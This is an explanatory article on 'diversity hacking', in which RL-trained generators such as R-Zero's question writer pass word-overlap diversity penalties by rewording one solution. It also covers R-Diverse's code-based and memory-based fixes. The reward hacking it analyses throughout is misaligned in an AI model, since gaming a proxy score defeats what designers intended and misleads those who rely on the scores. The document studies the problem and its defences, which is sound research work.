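# Diversity hacking: when a generator varies the surface and keeps the same solution

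## What diversity hacking is

Diversity hacking is a failure that can occur when an AI model is trained to produce outputs that score highly and differ from one another. The model meets the diversity requirement by changing features that do not matter while repeating the same underlying solution. The outputs may be exam questions, proofs, molecules or the movements of a simulated robot.

Suppose a language model writes maths exercises and loses points for repetition. One exercise describes a farm with chickens and rabbits, 35 heads and 94 legs, and asks for the number of rabbits. With x chickens and y rabbits, the solver writes x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, and gets 12 rabbits. The next exercise describes a car park with motorcycles and cars, 35 vehicles and 94 wheels, and asks for the number of cars. Almost every noun is different, but the equations and the answer are the same. A rule that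 compares wording counts these as two different exercises, though anyone who can solve one can solve the other. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write their own training questions, uses this pairing to show an automated judge what a duplicate looks like. The vehicle numbers here are invented to match the farm exercise.

### How training narrows a generator's outputs

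The generator is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every output it could produce and generates outputs by sampling from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning samples a batch of outputs, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the generator to make outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable, then repeats the process with the adjusted generator. For language models, the reward often comes from a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

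Either kind of reward stands in for something the designer could not fully specify. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls such a reward a proxy and points out that it gives the same score to quite different behaviours. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can both end in the right number. Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward as written without doing what its designer intended. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, adds that this does not require malice in the system, because whatever the measurement leaves out can stay unimproved. Diversity hacking is reward hacking that exploits the part of the reward meant to secure variety.

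Designers add such a part because reinforcement learning tends to narrow what a generator produces. A checker that gives every correct answer a 1 offers no reason to keep a second correct method alive, and a method can only gain from training if it turns up in the batch. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between two outcomes i and j changes in an idealised version of this process:

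$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct methods have probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and wrong answers take up the remaining 0.3. The average reward is 0.7, so each correct method has an advantage of 0.3, and the right-hand side is 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03. Because this is positive, the more common method's lead grows even though both methods earn the same reward. The effect weakens as wrong answers become rarer, because the advantage shrinks, but it never reverses.

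Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but their theorem covers only training on expected reward alone. Most practical methods also penalise the generator for drifting away from its starting model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) derive the optimal probabilities under that penalty. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they started with, so a rare good solution stays rare. When rewards differ, the odds in favour of the higher-reward output are multiplied by the exponential of the difference divided by the penalty's strength. At a strength of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Sinha and colleagues therefore trace the narrowing to the training updates, while GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues trace it to the objective itself. Neither group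 finds anything in the ordinary objective that would bring a neglected solution back.

Measurements support the theory's main point. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems that each have several valid solutions, and a checker that identifies which solution a correct answer uses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three standard methods on five kinds of task. Its correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. Before training, it could solve 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way; afterwards, it could do so for as few as 22, depending on the method. Larger models show the same concentration. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was always right, but it gave an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings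 per problem.

This narrowing is usually called mode collapse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines it for correct solutions: training concentrates the generator's successful outputs on a substantially smaller set of valid and distinct solutions than before. A generator that has only learned to stop giving wrong answers does not count as collapsed.

### Why people add a diversity filter

A diversity filter is any rule that discards, gives a zero score to, or penalises outputs judged too similar to others. Some designs instead reward outputs for being different, which gives the generator much the same incentive. In molecule design, "diversity filter" is also the name of a specific tool.

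One use is generating training data. In the set-up that Li and colleagues study, one model writes questions and a second model learns from them. The second model would learn little from a thousand rewordings of the same question.

Variety also matters in search, a common way to improve a language model's results by sampling many candidate answers and choosing among them by majority vote or with a scoring model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, compared equal-sized sets of candidates that differed only in how many mathematical approaches they covered. Sets with more approaches gave better results for all three of the small models they tried. But teaching a model to look for several approaches raised accuracy mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives.

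People who look for faults want variety because finding the same crash fifty times reveals only one bug. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), on automated testing of the ice-hockey game NHL26, withholds reward from a new agent whose final state is too close to those that earlier agents reached. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), which used a learning agent to search for hazards around a mobile robot, lists lack of diversity and reward hacking as problems for future work, and suggests rewarding dissimilar test cases to address the first. Diversity hacking happens when the agent exploits that diversity reward.

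### Surface features and underlying solutions

Whether a filter works depends on what it compares. A surface feature is a property, such as wording, a name or a constant, that can change without changing the underlying solution. The underlying solution is the part of an output, such as a method, a strategy or a molecular skeleton, that earns the reward and that the designer wants to see vary. In the farm exercise, the rabbits and the number 94 are surface features, and the pair of simultaneous equations is the underlying solution.

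The designer has to decide where the line runs, and the decision differs from task to task. In the problems of d'Aliberti and colleagues, two different routes to the same number count as different solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, while in graph colouring only a different final colouring counts. Lee and colleagues, who work on school and competition mathematics, say that two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

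- the mathematical tools, for example algebra against geometry;
- the way the solver sets the problem up, for example with an auxiliary function against direct substitution;
- the viewpoint, for example coordinates against classical geometric argument.

They gave this definition to 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees and collected two independent labels for each of 80 pairs of solutions. The two labels agreed on 80% of the pairs, which is decent for this kind of judgement, but they disagreed on the rest even with correct solutions and a written definition.

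A surface measure, such as word overlap, is a diversity score that responds to surface features. Embedding distance often does too. To compute it, a model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance between the lists. A content measure is a diversity score meant to respond only to differences in the underlying solution. The checker of d'Aliberti and colleagues is a content measure because it identifies which colouring or computation an answer contains and ignores the surrounding prose.

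### Three conditions

A training run shows diversity hacking when all of the following hold:

1. The outputs meet the diversity score. They pass the filter, or the score stays level or rises.
2. The underlying solution repeats, according to a content measure or to people who know the field.
3. Optimisation against the diversity score produced the gap between the two.

The last condition is the hardest to establish, because mode collapse would have narrowed the outputs anyway, so it requires a comparison run with the same training and no diversity term. Lee and colleagues made this comparison by training Qwen2.5-3B to solve maths problems and counting how many distinct approaches appeared, on average, among 16 correct solutions to the same problem. A language-model judge grouped the solutions by approach, after the researchers had checked it against the human labels. The untrained model covered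 2.30 approaches. Training for correctness alone reduced this to 1.79, and adding a reward for differences in wording reduced it to 1.52, while the wording score held up. Between steps 25 and 100 the wording score rose, and 80.6% of the gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

About two thirds of the total loss in that model is therefore ordinary mode collapse. The remaining third fits the definition of diversity hacking because it appears only when wording is rewarded. The order was the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B (1.96, 1.76 and 1.52).

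Two other diversity rewards in the same experiment are less clear cases of hacking. One counted distinct equations, and the other, from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), used embedding distance. On the 3B model both ended slightly above the run without a diversity reward, at 1.88 and 1.85, so on this comparison they slowed the collapse a little. On the 7B model both ended below that run. Failing to stop mode collapse is not enough to show that a reward was hacked.

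The wording and equation rewards come from DIVER, the method described in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025). To guard against reward hacking, DIVER caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct answers, so the generator cannot trade correctness for novelty. These safeguards do not stop a generator from writing out the same correct approach in many ways.

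### What the definition leaves out

Mode collapse without a filter is not diversity hacking, because there is no diversity score to exploit. When GPT-5.6 Sol keeps giving the same colouring, counting the distinct answers reveals the repetition. Diversity hacking is harder to notice because the diversity score that should reveal the repetition still looks good.

A measure can also fail when nobody has optimised anything against it. Lee and colleagues had finished solutions reworded without changing the approach, for instance by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. These local edits were enough to make two versions of one approach score as further apart than two solutions with different approaches, on both word overlap and embedding distance. No generator had trained on either score, so the test shows a weakness that training could exploit, rather than a case of hacking. A team that finds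 such a weakness in its own filter has a reason to check its runs for hacking.

Creative writing offers a borderline case of diversity hacking. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories from language models converge on similar emotional arcs and kinds of opening, even after training meant to preserve diversity. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward for quality. If that is right, the quality reward caused the convergence and the surface measures of diversity only failed to detect it, so this is a different kind of reward hacking.

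Sometimes surface variety is the goal. The reworded solutions in Lee and colleagues' test had to keep the same approach and change only the wording. People also want this kind of variety when they collect paraphrases to teach a system that two sentences mean the same thing. The same outputs would count as diversity hacking if the designer had asked for new methods.

### Forms and names

Diversity hacking takes three main forms. Restyling gives the same solution new wording, names or numbers, as in the move from the farm to the car park. Padding adds irrelevant material to an unchanged solution to make outputs look different, as when a generator in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* gave the correct answer to a school maths problem and then added random text. Recycling repeats earlier solutions that the filter no longer checks against, which is easy when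 the filter compares each output only with others in the same batch.

"Diversity hacking" is a description, not an established term, and published work uses other names for the pattern. Li and colleagues call it a "Diversity Illusion", which is "Surface" when questions differ in wording but need nearly the same reasoning, and "Local" when variety within a batch hides repetition across the run. Lee and colleagues describe a gap between surface-level and approach-level diversity. Two other papers use the general term "reward hacking". *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* applies it to its padded answers, and *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) applies it to a generator that must declare its strategy for an optimisation problem and could get a diversity bonus by changing only the declaration.

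## Why varying the surface is the cheapest way to pass

When a filter compares wording, a generator can pass by rewording its best solution or by switching to a different one, and rewording usually loses less reward.

### The argument

A function f maps each output x, such as the text of an exercise, to its underlying solution z, so z = f(x). Li and colleagues use this notation in *R-Diverse* for questions and the reasoning skills they require, and note that f is generally many-to-one. The farm and car-park exercises are two values of x with the same z.

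The argument's first assumption is that the reward depends only on the solution z, so every way of writing z has the same reward, r(z). The second is that the filter compares only the outputs and accepts a batch of n if every pair is at least a distance δ apart.

Let z* be the solution with the highest reward, and let N(z) be the largest number of ways to write z that are all at least δ apart. Suppose N(z*) is at least n. The generator can then fill the batch with n versions of z*. The filter accepts them, and each earns r(z*), which is the most any output could earn even with no filter. A batch of different solutions z₁, …, zₙ can also pass, but compared with the first batch it gives up

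$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r(z^*) - r(z_i)\bigr)$$

If z* is strictly better than every alternative, including even one other solution in the batch makes this loss positive. The highest-scoring batches that pass the filter therefore contain only z*. A filter that compared solutions would reject those batches, because n versions of z* are at distance zero from each other. To pass, the generator would have to include another solution and incur the loss.

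Some designs pay a bonus for difference instead of setting a threshold. *ProteinZero* (2025), a method for training a protein generator by reinforcement learning, includes a calculation for that case. Take a generator that always produces its best output y*, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shifting a little probability to another output y′ raises the total score if

$$r(y^*) - r(y') < \alpha\,(1 - c)$$

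where α is the weight of the bonus and c is the similarity between the two outputs. For a rewording the left side is zero, so any dissimilarity is enough. Suppose instead that y′ is a different solution earning 0.2 less, and that α is 0.5. The similarity then has to be below 0.6 before the move pays.

### The R-Zero reward

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one language model without any questions or answers from people. One copy, the Challenger, is the generator and writes maths questions. The other, the Solver, attempts each question ten times, and s is the share of attempts that give its most common answer. The Challenger's reward is highest when s is 0.5, because near-total agreement suggests that a question is too easy and very low agreement suggests that it is too hard or unclear.

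A repetition penalty supplies the pressure for variety, in three steps:

1. The training code computes a BLEU score for every pair of questions in the batch. BLEU is a measure of word overlap, originally for machine translation, that counts the short runs of words two texts share. The distance between two questions is 1 minus this score.
2. A clustering procedure groups questions that are close together, with a distance threshold of 0.5.
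3. Each question loses an amount equal to its cluster's share of the batch.

The code splits questions at spaces without changing capitals or punctuation, so the comparison treats "rabbits" and "rabbits?" as different words. Huang and colleagues say that any similarity measure could work and that they chose BLEU for speed, because the calculation runs many times during training. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a later system of the same kind that keeps the clustering and the penalty weight.

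*R-Diverse* gives the Challenger's reward as

$$R = \min(s,\,1-s) - \lambda\,\frac{|C|}{|B|}$$

where |C| is the number of questions in the cluster, |B| is the number in the batch, and λ is the penalty weight, which Huang and colleagues set to 1.

In the first of three invented batches, all eight questions are copies of one question with s = 0.5. They form a single cluster, so each earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The second batch contains eight rewordings of that question, different enough to fall into eight clusters. Each loses one eighth and earns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The third contains eight different problems. The Challenger missed the ideal difficulty on all of them, with s = 0.7, so each earns 0.3 − 0.125 = 0.175.

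| Batch of eight | Reward per question, clusters by wording | Reward per question, clusters by method |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, s = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rewordings, s = 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 |
| Different problems, s = 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

When questions are clustered by wording, rewording avoids almost the whole penalty and keeps the full difficulty reward, while real variety loses 0.2 per question. Clustering by method instead makes real variety score higher, because the eight rewordings fall into one cluster.

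The original paper uses a slightly different reward, max(0, 1 − 2|s − ½| − |C|/|B|), which doubles the difficulty term and keeps the total from going below zero. With word clusters, the rewards for the three batches are then 0, 0.875 and 0.475, in the same order. Multiplying the two terms instead of subtracting one would also leave the rewordings ahead.

Rewording can lower the penalty even when some of the reworded questions still land in the same cluster. If questions of one type split evenly into m clusters, each question gets 1/m of the penalty it would get if they were all in one cluster. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of splitting in R-Zero's own output, where the clustering spread the most common question type in a sample of 200 questions across 22 clusters.

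Batch size also matters. A question that leaves a cluster of c members for a cluster of its own lowers its penalty by (c − 1)/|B|. Rewording therefore raises the total reward as soon as the cluster has two members. A new problem that loses 0.2 in difficulty reward raises the total only if the penalty falls by more than 0.2. That requires a cluster of at least three in a batch of eight, and at least 27 in a batch of 128, the size Huang and colleagues list for Challenger training.

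### Why training finds rewordings first

The comparison so far has been between finished batches. Training has to reach such a batch from what the generator already produces, which gives rewordings a further advantage.

Training can reinforce only the outputs that are sampled, so the sampling settings matter. R-Zero samples at temperature 1.0, so it draws each word according to the model's own probabilities, except that a cut-off removes the least likely words. In a sixty-word question, many positions could be filled by any of several interchangeable words, and probably only a few positions determine which method the question needs. Sampling therefore produces many rewordings without any training. A new kind of problem may need an unlikely choice early in the text. If that choice has a probability of one in a thousand, a batch of 128 questions has a 12% chance of containing it at least once,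 and the chance rises to only 47% over the five Challenger updates in one R-Zero iteration.

Rewording a problem is also safer than writing a new one. The reworded problem requires the same calculation, so the Solver's answers will probably agree about as often as before. The difficulty of a new problem is harder to predict, and the reward falls if the problem is too easy or too hard. If a new problem is equally likely to have s = 0.3 or s = 0.7, its average s is the ideal 0.5, but its reward is 0.3 in both cases.

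The training method then compares outputs with each other. R-Zero uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of a group from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Two more invented batches, each treated as one group under the *R-Diverse* formula, show how this works out over time:

- **Early in training.** Five questions are near-copies in one cluster, two are rewordings in clusters of their own, and one is a different problem with s = 0.7. The copies earn −0.125 each, the rewordings 0.375 and the different problem 0.175. The average is 0.0375, so training reinforces both the rewordings and the different problem. But each rewording is 0.3375 above average and the different problem only 0.1375.
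- **Later in training.** Seven questions are rewordings in separate clusters, and one is a different problem with s = 0.7. The average is now 0.35. The different problem still earns 0.175, which is below average, so training makes it less probable.

The different problem earns the same reward in both batches, but once rewordings have raised the average, training starts to remove the variety that the penalty was meant to protect. If the clusters grouped questions by solution method, the seven rewordings in the second batch would earn −0.375 each, and the different problem would be well above average. When all eight questions are rewordings in separate clusters, every reward equals the average, so GRPO has no difference to learn from and the reward does not push the generator back toward different problems.

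As with reward hacking in general, the generator does not need to intend to deceive. It also does not need a model of the filter, or to recognize that two of its questions are the same. The update uses only the rewards and the probabilities of the sampled words, and it makes rewordings more common because they earn more than the average reward.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, or from some other reference model, is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts:

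$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_x \pi(x)\log \pi_0(x)$$

Here π is the trained generator and π₀ is the reference model. The first part, the entropy H, rewards spreading probability over many outputs. The second part penalizes outputs more when the reference model rarely produces them. The penalty is 4.6 units larger for an output with a reference probability of one in a thousand than for one with a probability of one in ten. R-Zero gives the penalty a weight of 0.01, so this difference lowers the reward by 0.046.

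Spreading out sounds like protection against repetition, but the spread can consist entirely of rewordings. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the distribution that is best under this penalty, with β as its weight:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Now suppose, as before, that every version of a solution earns r(z). Adding up the versions gives the total probability of each solution:

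$$\pi^*(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

All versions of a solution z are multiplied by the same exponential factor, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference model, but the factor can differ greatly between solutions. The optimal generator therefore keeps all of the reference model's variety in how it writes a solution but can lose nearly all of the variety in which solution it writes. If the reference model's phrasing is already varied enough to pass the filter, the filter adds no pressure.

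The penalty can keep an output's probability above zero without preventing collapse in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that every output with a probability above zero in the reference model keeps one, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed penalty cannot prevent collapse in general, because almost all the probability goes to one strategy when the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β. Both proofs can be right. If two solutions start out equally likely and differ by 0.2 in reward, a β of 0.01 leaves the weaker one with a probability of about one in 485 million, which is above zero but so low that a training run would almost certainly never sample it.

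A stronger penalty can preserve real variety if the starting model has it. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried six penalty weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. On the PantryPlan task, the untrained model already scored 0.91 for solution diversity. At the largest weight, 0.3, the trained model scored 0.931 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the same weight gave a diversity score of only 0.099 and a success rate of 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearses stored solutions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the penalty preserves some diversity when the starting model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy.

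R-Zero is a partial exception to this analysis. In the formula Huang and colleagues print, the penalty compares the Challenger, which is R-Zero's generator, with its own previous version. The penalty therefore limits how far each update moves the Challenger but does not tie it permanently to the original model. Small updates still favour nearby outputs, which are mostly rewordings.

### Where the argument weakens

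**Solutions with equal reward.** If several solutions earn exactly r(z*), a batch of different methods earns the same reward as a batch of rewordings. The starting proportions then matter most, because training with a KL penalty, if it converges, preserves the proportions between equally rewarded options, as *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also proves. A generator that used one method 95% of the time before training would still do so afterwards, and about two thirds of its batches of eight would contain only that method. In practice, training can reduce variety further. Sinha and colleagues note that trained generators often collapse onto a few of several options with equal or nearly equal rewards.

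Different methods probably earn exactly the same expected reward less often than it seems. A checker may give every correct answer a 1, but the generator will not carry out every method equally well. If it gets the right answer 90% of the time with algebra and 60% with geometry, switching to geometry lowers the expected reward by 0.3. Where methods do tie, a surface filter may help a little, because a new method often brings new wording. This might explain why two of the diversity rewards that Lee and colleagues tested slightly slowed the collapse in their smaller model.

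This argument depends on every version of a solution earning the same reward. In R-Zero that is only approximately true, because a question's wording can affect how the Solver answers it. Suppose a rewording makes the question clearer and s rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The difficulty reward falls to 0.2, and a different problem with s = 0.7 now earns more. Rewording is the better option only while it loses less reward than changing the solution would.

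Sensitivity to wording can also lead the generator to write vaguer questions. An easy question with s = 0.9 earns 0.1 before the penalty. A vague rewording that splits the Solver's answers evenly would raise this to 0.5 and lower the word overlap. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues found that invalid questions, including ambiguous ones, became more common as R-Zero ran, but they did not test whether the repetition penalty contributed.

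The best solution, z*, may have too few rewordings to fill a batch. The number N(z) counts versions that are all far apart, and it can be much smaller than the number of possible versions. For example, an exercise template with five blanks and three choices for each has 243 versions. If the filter requires any two to differ in all five blanks, at most three can appear together, because the first blank has only three possible values. Once the versions of z* run out, the best batch includes as many versions of the second-best solution as the filter and the remaining places allow, and so on. With three versions per solution, a batch of eight needs three solutions, far fewer than the eight that the designer may have wanted.

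Raising the distance threshold or comparing each output with all the generator's earlier ones therefore forces some real variety. But a strict surface filter also blocks problems that are worded alike and have different solutions. "In how many ways can eight people sit in a row?" and "In how many ways can eight people sit around a round table?" share most of their words, but the second requires the solver to recognise that rotations of the table count as the same seating. A filter strict enough to stop extensive rewording could easily reject one of the two.

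**A new method that comes more easily than a distant rewording.** Under the KL penalty, an output's final probability depends on both its reward and its starting probability. A new solution ends up more common than a distant rewording of z* if

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_0(\text{new solution})}{\pi_0(\text{rewording})} > r(z^*) - r(z_{\text{new}})$$

With a reward gap of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the new solution has to start out about 7.4 times as likely as the rewording. That could happen with short programs, where the generator may be able to write two standard algorithms and would rarely write either in a convoluted way. With a β of 0.01, the required ratio rises to about 485 million, and the reward gap determines the outcome in nearly every case.

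## A measured case: a question generator in self-play training

In theory, R-Zero's repetition penalty rewards rewording old problems more than writing new ones. *R-Diverse* (Li and colleagues, February 2026; International Conference on Machine Learning 2026) examines what a real Challenger did, following R-Zero's questions over five rounds of training. It then replaces the word-overlap penalty with one that compares solution methods and keeps a record of earlier questions.

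### How R-Zero improves and then declines

Each round of R-Zero has two stages. In the first, the Challenger trains for five steps while the Solver stays fixed. In the second, the Challenger stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. The training code keeps a question if between three and seven of the Solver's ten attempts give the most common answer, and it treats that answer as correct. The Solver then trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain.

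Huang and colleagues tested the Solver on seven sets of maths problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about four billion parameters, rose from 42.57 before training to about 49 after three rounds, then dropped. The score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round.

Wrong answer keys were an obvious possible cause of the decline. Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini check the majority answers, and it found 71.0% correct in the 4B model's first round and 42.2% in its fourth. But the smallest model began to get worse when 70.6% of its answers were still correct, while the 4B model kept improving until only 48.8% were. Huang and colleagues concluded that wrong answers could not be the whole explanation. They suggested a loss of diversity as another cause but did not measure it.

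### The penalty fell while repetition rose

Li and colleagues measured this repetition with two scores that compare the programs needed to solve the questions rather than the questions' wording. Repetition within a round is the average similarity between pairs of questions from that round. Repetition across rounds gives equal weight to each new question's similarity to its closest earlier question and its average similarity to all earlier questions. As R-Zero trained, the word-overlap penalty kept falling while both repetition scores kept rising.

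They trace this divergence to restyling within rounds and recycling across them, since the penalty compares only wording and only questions in the same batch. An appendix illustrates the repetition with three sets of generated questions:

- Three questions ask how many arrangements of the letters of MATHEMATICS keep all the vowels apart. One begins "Find the number of ways to arrange", another "How many ways can you arrange", and the third "How many ways are there to arrange".
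- Three questions ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers. The given numbers are 3, 4 and 5 in one question, 5, 7 and 11 in another, and 3, 5 and 7 in the last.
- Two questions ask for the number of ways to colour a row of houses so that no neighbours match. One has ten houses and three colours. The other has twenty houses, ten colours and a mayor who chooses them.

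R-Zero's settings would catch most of this repetition within a single batch, although Li and colleagues present all of it as repetition that a word-overlap measure would miss. The BLEU distances between the three MATHEMATICS questions are about 0.37, 0.43 and 0.52. R-Zero's clustering merges groups whose average distance is below 0.5, so it would put all three in one cluster. The divisibility questions are closer still, at about 0.3 or less. Only the two house questions, at about 0.8, would be in separate clusters.

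The MATHEMATICS questions were not penalized as repeats because the Challenger wrote them in different rounds, so they are a better example of recycling than of restyling. Even in the same batch of 128, sharing a cluster with two other questions would have lowered each question's score by only 2/128 of a point, or about 0.016. *Questioning the Questions* provides better evidence of restyling, because it reports that R-Zero's clustering split one common question type into 22 clusters.

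The examples also show how hard it is to tell whether two questions need the same skill. Li and colleagues say that all three divisibility questions require the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result about numbers with given remainders. The answers are 3, 20 and 54. A solver can see the first answer at a glance, because 3, 4 and 5 are consecutive, while the last takes some work. In the second house question, each house gets a "unique" colour, which is impossible with twenty houses and ten colours, so the question repeats the first only if the reader ignores "unique".

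### Comparing questions by their solution code

The first repair changes what the penalty compares. It has three steps:

1. **Translate the question into code.** Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing programs, turns each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The instructions forbid comments and meaningful names such as "apple" or "speed". Numbers from the question become inputs called n1, n2 and so on, and unknowns become x and y.
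2. **Embed the code.** A second model, Jina-Code-Embeddings-1.5B, turns the function into a list of numbers. Li and colleagues include this step because two programs with the same procedure can still differ in their constants or in small choices of syntax.
3. **Compare the embeddings.** The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. R-Diverse uses this similarity in place of BLEU when it clusters the batch.

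The farm exercise becomes a function that takes n1 = 35 and n2 = 94, sets up the equations x + y = n1 and 2x + 4y = n2, and returns y. The car-park exercise should produce the same function, so the two questions would fall into one cluster and share the larger penalty.

The measure depends on the coding model using the same procedure for the same problem. Li and colleagues set its temperature to zero, so it always outputs the most likely next word, which helps. But one program can count the house colourings with a formula and another can list every case, and the two look quite different. The training code also never runs the programs, so an incorrect one counts as much as a correct one. Li and colleagues argue that even an imperfect program usually preserves the structure of the calculation. They acknowledge that the method may not carry over to subjects that are hard to express as code.

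If a question is ambiguous or contradictory, the coding model is instructed to work out what the writer probably meant and solve that. A broken question can then get the same program as a sound one, so this instruction could hide a different fault from the measure.

Huang and colleagues said they chose BLEU for its speed, but the code-based measure turned out not to be slower. A round of R-Diverse took about 6 hours on the 4B model, compared with 7.5 for R-Zero, though part of that saving came from an unrelated change to the training schedule. Li and colleagues say comparing embeddings takes slightly less time than computing BLEU for every pair.

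### Remembering earlier questions

The second repair addresses recycling. At the end of each round, R-Diverse stores the embeddings of the questions whose difficulty was suitable for training. A new question q then pays a memory penalty:

$$P(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,m(q) - 0.5\,]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,a(q) - 0.25\,]_+$$

Here m(q) is the question's highest similarity to any stored question, and a(q) is its average similarity to all of them. The brackets turn negative values into zero, so mild resemblance is not penalized. R-Diverse subtracts both this penalty and the penalty for repetition within the batch from the difficulty reward.

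The two terms detect different kinds of repetition. A restyled copy of a single old question has a high m. Only the average term detects a question that is moderately similar to hundreds of old ones but closely matches none of them.

In an invented example, a restyled old question gets the ideal difficulty reward of 0.5, with m = 0.95 and a = 0.35. Its memory penalty is 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.275, which leaves 0.225. A new kind of problem misses the ideal difficulty and gets 0.3, with m = 0.6 and a = 0.25. Its memory penalty is 0.05, which leaves 0.25. With the memory penalty, the new problem scores slightly higher, provided the batch penalty is the same for both.

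The penalty does not rule out recycling, however. The first term penalizes an exact copy of one stored question by at most 0.25, half the maximum difficulty reward. If few other stored questions resemble the copy, the second term adds little to the penalty, and the copy can still receive a higher reward than a new problem of poorly judged difficulty.

R-Diverse also uses the memory for replay. From the second round on, old questions make up 30% of the Solver's training set, so that it keeps training on earlier material as the Challenger's questions change. This repetition is deliberate and does not replace the Challenger's search for new questions.

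### Effect on maths scores

The table gives the average maths score for Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero's scores for the first four rounds come from Huang and colleagues. Its fifth-round score comes from Li and colleagues' own run, in which R-Zero scored 49.1 at round 3.

| Round | R-Zero | R-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.57 | 42.58 |
| 1 | 48.06 | 48.98 |
| 2 | 48.44 | 50.07 |
| 3 | 49.12 | 50.68 |
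| 4 | 46.52 | 51.63 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 52.59 |

By round 5, R-Zero had lost almost everything it had gained, while R-Diverse was still improving. The contrast was weaker with the 8B model, where R-Zero fell from 54.69 to 53.1 and R-Diverse reached 56.46.

Li and colleagues also checked that the new penalties did not make the questions too easy or too hard. They sampled 200 questions from each round and used GPT-4o to supply the correct answers. In every round, the Solver that the Challenger was training against got between 47.0% and 50.5% right, close to the 50% target. The questions also became harder. The first-round Solver's score fell from 55.0% on first-round questions to 41.0% on fifth-round questions.

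They then removed parts of R-Diverse one at a time:

| Part removed | Maths average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.59 | – |
| Whole memory component | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| Both memory penalties, replay kept | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| Highest-similarity penalty only | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| Average-similarity penalty only | 50.64 | −1.95 |
| Replay only | 51.18 | −1.41 |
| Whole code-based measure | 50.50 | −2.09 |
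| Translation into code only | 50.79 | −1.80 |
| Embedding comparison only | 51.05 | −1.54 |

These results suggest that recycling did at least as much damage as restyling. The system ended 0.55 points above R-Zero's best score with the code-based measure but no memory, and 1.43 points above it with memory but no code-based measure. If these figures are from the fifth round, as the full system's is, either component alone also prevented most of R-Zero's late decline.

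The smaller differences may be noise. Li and colleagues report one score per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and some of the tests are unstable. On AIME25, a set of competition problems, R-Diverse scored 2.19 in round 2 and 16.04 in round 4. That swing moves the seven-test average by about two points, as much as several of the changes in the table. Huang and colleagues give R-Zero's third-round average as 49.93, 49.12 and 49.07 in different places. R-Zero's fall of more than six points is too large for this kind of noise to explain, but the exact ranking of R-Diverse's parts is uncertain.

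### How much the repetition fell

A higher maths score does not prove that the questions became more varied. Li and colleagues' evidence for that is mainly their embedding scores and GPT-4o's judgments.

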